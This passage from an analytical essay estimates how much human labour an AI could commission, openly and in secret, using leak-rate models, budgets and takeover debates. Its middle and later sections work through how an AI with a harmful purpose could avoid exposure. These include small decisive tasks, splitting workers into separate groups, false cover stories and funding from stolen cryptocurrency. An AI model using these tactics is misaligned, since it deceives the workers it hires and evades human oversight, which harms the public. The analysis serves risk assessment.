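| Catches half of failures, one repeat | 59% |
| Catches 90% of failures, one repeat | 86% |
| Catches 90% of failures, unlimited repeats | 90% |

Even unlimited repeats leave a 10 per cent chance of failure, because nobody redoes a faulty step that looks right. A better check would therefore help more than a third or fourth attempt.

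Checking can save money even when each check costs as much as the step it covers. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), which models people who hand tasks to an AI, treats checking as a trade-off between success and cost, and the same trade-off applies when an AI hires people. At $25 per step, the job costs $500 without checks, but only 36 per cent of attempts succeed, so each success costs about $1,395. If every check also costs $25, the job costs about $1,023 including repeats, or $1,183 per success. An employer who skips the checks would also need a way to tell which attempt had worked.

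Steps in real jobs are rarely independent. If one worker in 20 gets everything wrong and the others never fail, each step and the whole job both succeed 95 per cent of the time, and the figure of 36 per cent is far too low. Assuming independence also makes repeating a step look more useful than it is. If a step failed because the instruction was wrong, a worker who follows it again will probably fail again, and the AI that wrote the instruction may approve the result. Mona did not know that its café lacked a stove, so it could not have caught its own mistake by checking that the eggs had arrived.

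Undetected errors are worst in parts that later work will cover. A loose electrical connection is easy to photograph while the wall is open. Once someone has plastered and painted over it, finding the fault may mean opening the wall again. *Intelligent AI Delegation* notes that errors may be discovered long after a task is marked complete, and argues that employers should plan for verification when they design the task. By the time an AI discovers the loose connection, it may have released the payment and lost contact with the electrician.

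### What secrecy does to quality

Workers can sometimes correct a bad instruction if they know what the work is for. *AssemblyLens* (2026) used AI to write furniture-assembly instructions for blind people. Even after people had corrected earlier stages, only 31 of 34 sets passed a technical check. One that failed didn't say that the locking nuts needed tightening from both above and below. A worker who knows she is building a desk may tighten them anyway, because people will lean on it, but she has less reason to if the employer has told her only that she is assembling "frame 7".

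Background knowledge matters even when everyone gets the same instructions. In *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026), people tried to help robots by following requests written by language models. Experts succeeded in 74 per cent of trials and novices in 57.5 per cent. At those rates, experts would complete three independent requests in a row about 40 per cent of the time, and novices about 19 per cent. Novices did slightly better with the models' requests than with requests written by people, so the models' writing was not obviously the cause of their lower success rate. A worker whose employer conceals the purpose of a task lacks some of the same background, although nobody in this study was hiding anything.

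Secrecy also makes checking harder. A second worker who checks the first is another possible witness, and a video of the whole job may reveal its purpose. Dividing the work keeps each worker from knowing that purpose but creates more places where parts have to fit together. Two workers can each follow their drawing exactly and still produce plates whose holes don't line up, and neither will notice if they never see the other's plate.

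Giving workers a false purpose harms quality less if it sets the same requirements as the real one. SCOPE's machinists could cut accurate parts while believing that the parts were for the oil and gas industry. But Khan's network still needed Urs Tinner, who knew the real purpose, to supervise them. An AI could do some of that supervision if it could see enough of the work.

An employer with nothing to hide can tell the worker what a rooftop sensor is meant to measure. The worker may then point out that the chosen corner is sheltered from the wind and suggest the other chimney. A worker who thinks the sensor is a signal booster would probably mount it securely in the sheltered corner and send a photograph that shows nothing wrong.

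## How much labour an AI could commission, openly and in secret

An estimate of how much labour an AI could buy has to allow for the cost of useless work and of the people who check the work. A wind sensor installed in a sheltered corner, for example, costs as much as one installed in the open. If the plan also has to stay hidden, every extra worker is one more person who might expose it.

### What $10 million buys

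Suppose an AI has $10 million to spend on hiring people in one year. At $25 an hour, plus 20 per cent in platform and payment fees, each hour costs $30, so the money buys about 333,000 hours. A full-time worker works about 2,000 hours a year, so that equals about 167 full-time workers.

If checking adds 20 per cent to the cost, an hour costs $36 and the AI can afford about 278,000 hours. If 70 per cent of them produce something usable, it gets about 194,000 useful hours, or 97 worker-years. The 70 per cent is a guess, and it would be far too high for a long job in which one bad step spoils the result.

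| Budget | Hourly wage | Share of work that is usable | Useful worker-years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $100,000 | $25 | 70% | 1 |
| $10 million | $25 | 40% | 56 |
| $10 million | $25 | 70% | 97 |
| $10 million | $25 | 90% | 125 |
| $10 million | $10 | 70% | 243 |
| $10 million | $60 | 70% | 41 |
| $1.5 billion | $25 | 70% | about 14,600 |

The smallest budget is the one Andon Labs gave Luna to open its shop. Neither of the lab's two businesses looks able to pay for 167 workers. The shop loses money, and at its early pace the café would take in only about $120,000 a year before paying for coffee, rent or wages.

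An AI that writes software could probably earn more than one that sells candles. Christina Chapman's clients brought in about $5.7 million a year from remote jobs, which they got by fraud but often did well enough to keep. An AI that sold the same work openly could not count on the same pay. Damon Binder of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving points out in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that AI is typically far cheaper than people at tasks it can already do, such as routine translation. Customers who know they are dealing with an AI will expect a similar discount.

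The largest budget is the amount the FBI says North Korea stole from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025. It is a high-end comparison, not a realistic budget, because thieves can rarely spend such a sum freely. Exchanges watch for the stolen coins, and the issuers of some coins can freeze them.

An AI could hire 167 workers without pushing up wages, because so many people do this kind of work. The World Bank estimated in 2023 that between 154 million and 435 million people do gig work online, and 167 workers would be about one in 900,000 of the lower figure. RentAHuman alone lists over 787,000 profiles. Far fewer people would be available for errands on a particular street.

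The estimate also leaves out tools, materials and premises. SCOPE, the Malaysian workshop that made centrifuge parts, charged about $3.4 million for work that took some 30 people perhaps 16 months. That is about $85,000 per worker-year, compared with $60,000 in this estimate before the cost of checking, even though wages were much lower in Malaysia than in America.

### If one worker in a hundred talks

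Suppose the AI's purpose is harmful, and each of the 167 workers has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it during the year, whatever the others do. The chance that neither of two workers exposes it is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98 per cent. For all 167, the chance that nobody exposes it is 0.99¹⁶⁷, or about 19 per cent. The formula is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is each worker's chance of exposing the scheme and n is the number of workers. If p is only 0.1 per cent, the scheme has about an 85 per cent chance of staying hidden.

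| People | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 95% | 99.5% | 99.95% |
| 167 | 19% | 85% | 98% |
| 1,000 | under 0.01% | 37% | 90% |
| 25,000 | practically zero | practically zero | 8% |

With five people, the AI will probably keep its secret at any of these rates. With 167, it will probably fail if the rate is 1 per cent and probably succeed if it is 0.1 per cent, and it has no good way to find out beforehand which rate applies.

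These figures assume that the same people stay all year. If everyone left after a month, as the parcel reshippers did, filling 167 places would take about 2,000 people. Former workers can still go to the police. If each person has a 0.1 per cent chance of doing so, the probability that the work stays secret falls from 85 to about 13 per cent.

The formula also assumes that workers act independently, which they don't. Two workers who meet may work out together what neither had guessed alone, and a single arrest can lead investigators to everyone else. The formula therefore underestimates the risk of a large workforce.

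A shared cover story can have the opposite effect. Suppose the story is equally likely to fool everybody or to be weak, and a weak story gives each worker a 2 per cent chance of exposing the scheme. The average chance per worker is still 1 per cent, but the scheme now has about a 52 per cent chance of staying hidden, up from 19 per cent. If the story is weak, the AI should expect three or four workers to report the scheme.

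Workers also differ in what they know. Suppose a manager who understands the whole plan has a 30 per cent chance of exposing it, and each of the other 166 workers has a 0.1 per cent chance. The plan then has about a 59 per cent chance of staying hidden. An AI that did the manager's job itself would raise this to 85 per cent and avoid relying on well-informed helpers such as the Tinners.

### Estimating the rate from exposed secrets

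In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) tried to estimate p from real cases. He wanted to test conspiracy claims, such as that NASA faked the Moon landings, by working out how soon somebody would have given the secret away.

If N people share a secret and each has a chance p of revealing it in a year, the chance that at least one reveals it that year is φ = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. Grimes treats φ as a constant yearly rate, so the chance of exposure within t years is L = 1 − e^(−φt). To estimate p, he took three secrets that had come out and assumed that each had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did.

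| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | p, per person per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internet surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA) | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| The Tuskegee study, which left Black men's syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| Unsound forensic evidence from the FBI's laboratory | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

At the lowest rate, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with a 5 per cent risk of exposure, compared with only about 42 at the FBI rate.

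At these rates, the chance of exposure with 167 workers over one year is between 0.07 and 4 per cent. Even the FBI rate is about a quarter of the 0.1 per cent used above. Taken at face value, Grimes's figures would mean that an AI could hire all 167 and almost certainly stay hidden.

Grimes's leak rates are a poor guide to hired workers, though, mainly because he counted everyone in an institution. *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen, 2022) objects that most NSA employees may have known nothing about the surveillance. Grimes used the larger number on purpose, because it gives a lower leak rate per person and so favours the conspirators. That was a sensible precaution for his argument about the Moon landings, but an estimate of an AI's chances of secrecy should err towards a higher rate. If only 300 of the 30,000 NSA employees knew, the rate among them would be about 0.04 per cent, a hundred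 times higher.

Hagen's other main objection is that all three secrets came out. Nobody can add undiscovered secrets to the sample, and leaving them out makes p look too high. Grimes accepts that this bias is possible but thinks most conspiracies leak faster than his estimate, because even small ones such as Watergate came out quickly. But Watergate is also an exposed secret, so citing it doesn't answer the objection.

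A leak doesn't always expose a secret. In 2006, a technician at the telephone company AT&T alleged that it was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. Congress took an interest, but little happened. Hagen thinks Edward Snowden succeeded in exposing the agency's surveillance in 2013 because he had proof. A worker hired by an AI would usually have some proof in a chat history, but it might show only that someone wanted a loading bay photographed.

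The philosopher M Dentith, whom Hagen discusses, adds that the people who revealed Grimes's three secrets had not taken part in them. Hagen replies that they still worked inside the institutions. For an AI, n should therefore include people who are never on its payroll, such as a worker's husband or the landlord of a rented workshop.

### Mistakes in the model

Readers found a mathematical error within days of publication. Grimes had also modelled groups that shrink as members die, and his curves showed the total chance of exposure falling over time, which is impossible because an exposed secret stays exposed. nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, compared this to dead patients coming back to life. In the same exchange, Martin Robbins objected that three cases could not support a general rate when one was over 50 times the others. The journal's handling editor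 replied that three estimates were better than none.

In *Correction* (2016), Grimes fixed the formula by adding up φ over time instead of multiplying its final value by t. His results for groups of constant size did not change. The fix matters for an employer with high turnover, because the number of people who know something grows every month. At the FBI rate, replacing all 167 workers every month raises the chance of exposure within a year from 4 per cent to about 20 per cent.

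The model still has another fault, because its results depend on the unit of time. φ is a probability, so it cannot exceed 1, however many people share the secret. With time measured in years, even a group of millions therefore takes three years to reach a 95 per cent chance of exposure. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, used weeks instead and found that a plot involving 886,640 drug company employees would reach 95 per cent in 45 weeks. The yearly version gives about three years for the same group and practically the same p. For a group of 167, the two versions give nearly the same answer.

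### Rates from hired workers

The laptop farms resemble an AI's workforce more closely than the NSA does. In the Chapman, Wang, Prince and Knoot cases, about 11 facilitators and assistants worked a combined 32 years or so, and the authorities stopped all four schemes. That is one exposure for every eight years of work, or a risk of about 12 per cent per person per year. At that rate, 167 people would have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of keeping a secret for a year.

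But this sample contains only farms the authorities found. If nine similar farms escaped for every one they caught, the rate would be about 1.2 per cent, and 167 people would have about a 13 per cent chance of avoiding exposure. Nobody knows the real ratio. The 12 per cent also includes schemes that came to light for any reason, not just those exposed because a helper talked.

How much labour an AI could commission in secret also depends on what counts as exposure. The search of Chapman's house did not stop the North Korean programmers. An AI that divided its workers into groups could likewise continue after one group was discovered, provided that group's payments and messages did not lead investigators to the others.

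The best example of unwitting workers is SCOPE, whose staff worked for up to 40 worker-years in total without anyone raising an alarm. But that record is compatible with a true reporting rate as high as about 7 per cent per worker per year, so it doesn't show that 167 workers would stay quiet.

For serious violence, even 1 per cent is probably too low, because some of the apparent volunteers would be undercover officers.

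### A job for five people

Ninety-seven worker-years would be enough for many simple, separate errands, such as putting weather sensors on about 97,000 roofs at two hours each. They would achieve much less on a project that needs a trained team, such as Libya's centrifuge plant.

Scenarios in which an AI does enormous harm with very little help depend on a small, decisive task, such as mixing the vials in Yudkowsky's scenario. Five people could do a job like that. Even if each had a 1 per cent chance of exposing it, the job would have a 95 per cent chance of staying secret, and $10 million would pay them $2 million each. Designing a task so powerful that five people are enough is then a much bigger obstacle than money or secrecy. Another 162 workers would be little help if one of the five made a mistake that nobody noticed.

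An AI trying to replace the human economy, or just to keep its own computers running for decades, would need far more labour than this. It might also need to hide much less, because a company can openly use AI to direct its staff.

### Could open direction raise output tenfold?

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, argue that AI could greatly increase physical production by directing people in manual work, even before robots replace many workers. Workers might carry phones with cameras and microphones so that the AI could watch each of them and give advice on the spot. It could use the same data to improve whole factories and coordinate people on complicated projects.

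They multiply three gains:

- **Better workers, about 2 times.** In one study of mostly manual jobs, a worker three standard deviations above the mean, better than all but about one in 700, produced 1.6 times the average. In another the figure was 1.9.
- **Better-run firms, about 3 times.** Firms two standard deviations above the mean are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the average. Davidson and Hadshar stop at two because AI advice cannot quickly replace old machinery.
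- **More manual workers, about 2 times.** People whose office jobs AI has taken over could move into physical work.

The product is 12, which they round to about ten. They call the essay a rough research note and say the speed of the change would depend on regulation and how well people adapt. They also warn that higher productivity might leave workers with less freedom.

Multiplying the factors probably counts some gains twice. A firm may be three times as productive as the average partly because it employs better workers, and the factor for better workers already covers some of that gain. Knowing what the best worker does also doesn't make everyone else as quick or strong.

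More labour also needs more equipment and materials. Steelworks and chemical plants already run day and night, so doubling the staff would not double output without more furnaces and other equipment. Tenfold output is easier to imagine in repair work, or in factories that switch from cars to more valuable products such as robots, than in factories making ten times as much of everything. People may also work less hard for a machine, as they did in the Polish experiment with computer files.

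Another criticism is that the estimate may be too low. In the comments on *the industrial explosion*, a forum copy of the essay, a reader passed on David Manheim's concern that the calculation assumes a normal distribution of ability. If a few workers are many times better than the average, bringing others closer to their level could add much more than a factor of two. Benjamin Todd replied, as quoted in another copy of the essay, that the studies he had seen usually found normally distributed output.

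None of this would help a secret employer much, because the gains depend on constant recording and on running whole firms.

Binder considers a later stage, when AI could do all human mental work and operate robots. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers released from the other 19 could move to the remaining one. Production could then grow 20-fold before it needed more people. This assumes that the released workers, such as former accountants, can learn the remaining task and will go where it needs doing.

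### A thousand people or tens of millions

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Timothy B. Lee and Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, disagree about how long AI will need people. Cotra uses the term "self-sufficient AI" for systems that could maintain themselves and keep increasing their numbers if every human died. Such systems would have to run power plants and mines, make chips and repair their own robots. Cotra thinks this will more likely than not be possible within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years.

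Cotra asked about an easier milestone, in which a thousand unskilled people wearing earpieces and head cameras sustain the AIs by following instructions. Lee agreed that people directed in this way could do the physical work a decade or more before robots could do everything at a reasonable cost. He thought sustaining the AIs would take tens of millions of people, and he hoped people wouldn't put up with it.

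Cotra and Lee differed partly because of a misunderstanding. Cotra meant that millions of robots would do most of the physical work, with thousands of people helping. Lee still thought thousands were too few, because jobs such as climbing telephone poles, cutting timber and crawling under buildings to connect cables are scattered around the world. If a mine in Chile supplies something essential, someone has to be there to do the 1 per cent of the work that the robot can't. When Lee tried to add up such jobs, he was unsure whether the total would be millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions.

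Lee's argument is strong against a scenario with a thousand people living in one place. It is weaker against one where robots can also travel and climb, and much of the disagreement is about how soon that will happen. Cotra thinks control software limits today's humanoid robots more than their bodies do, so better AI would quickly make them useful. Lee expects hands, batteries and repairs to remain difficult, and a robot whose elbow wears out after a week adds repair work.

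They also disagree about whether an AI would have the unwritten knowledge it would need to pass on to workers through an earpiece. Lee suggests that if every employee of the semiconductor industry vanished, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on these jobs by then because it is profitable, and that a capable AI could learn the rest by experiment.

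Cotra and Lee hardly disagree about the present. Cotra guesses that the current AI population depends on tens of millions of people, and Lee accepted this. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposes measuring dependence by how much a sector's output would fall if every human stopped working in it. She says it would still fall by 100 per cent in every major sector.

The number matters to Cotra because an AI could coerce a few thousand people, or find that many willing to help it, much more easily than millions. Elsewhere Cotra writes that AI systems might take effective control of the world while still relying on people for important physical tasks. An AI could therefore be dangerous without being fully self-sufficient.

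At $30 an hour, a thousand full-time workers would cost $60 million a year. A thief with the Bybit money could pay them for 25 years, if it could spend the money. Ten million workers would cost $600 billion a year, which an AI could hardly pay unless the workers made things people wanted to buy. It could not keep the scheme secret either, because even at Grimes's lowest rate, about 40 of the workers would reveal it every year.
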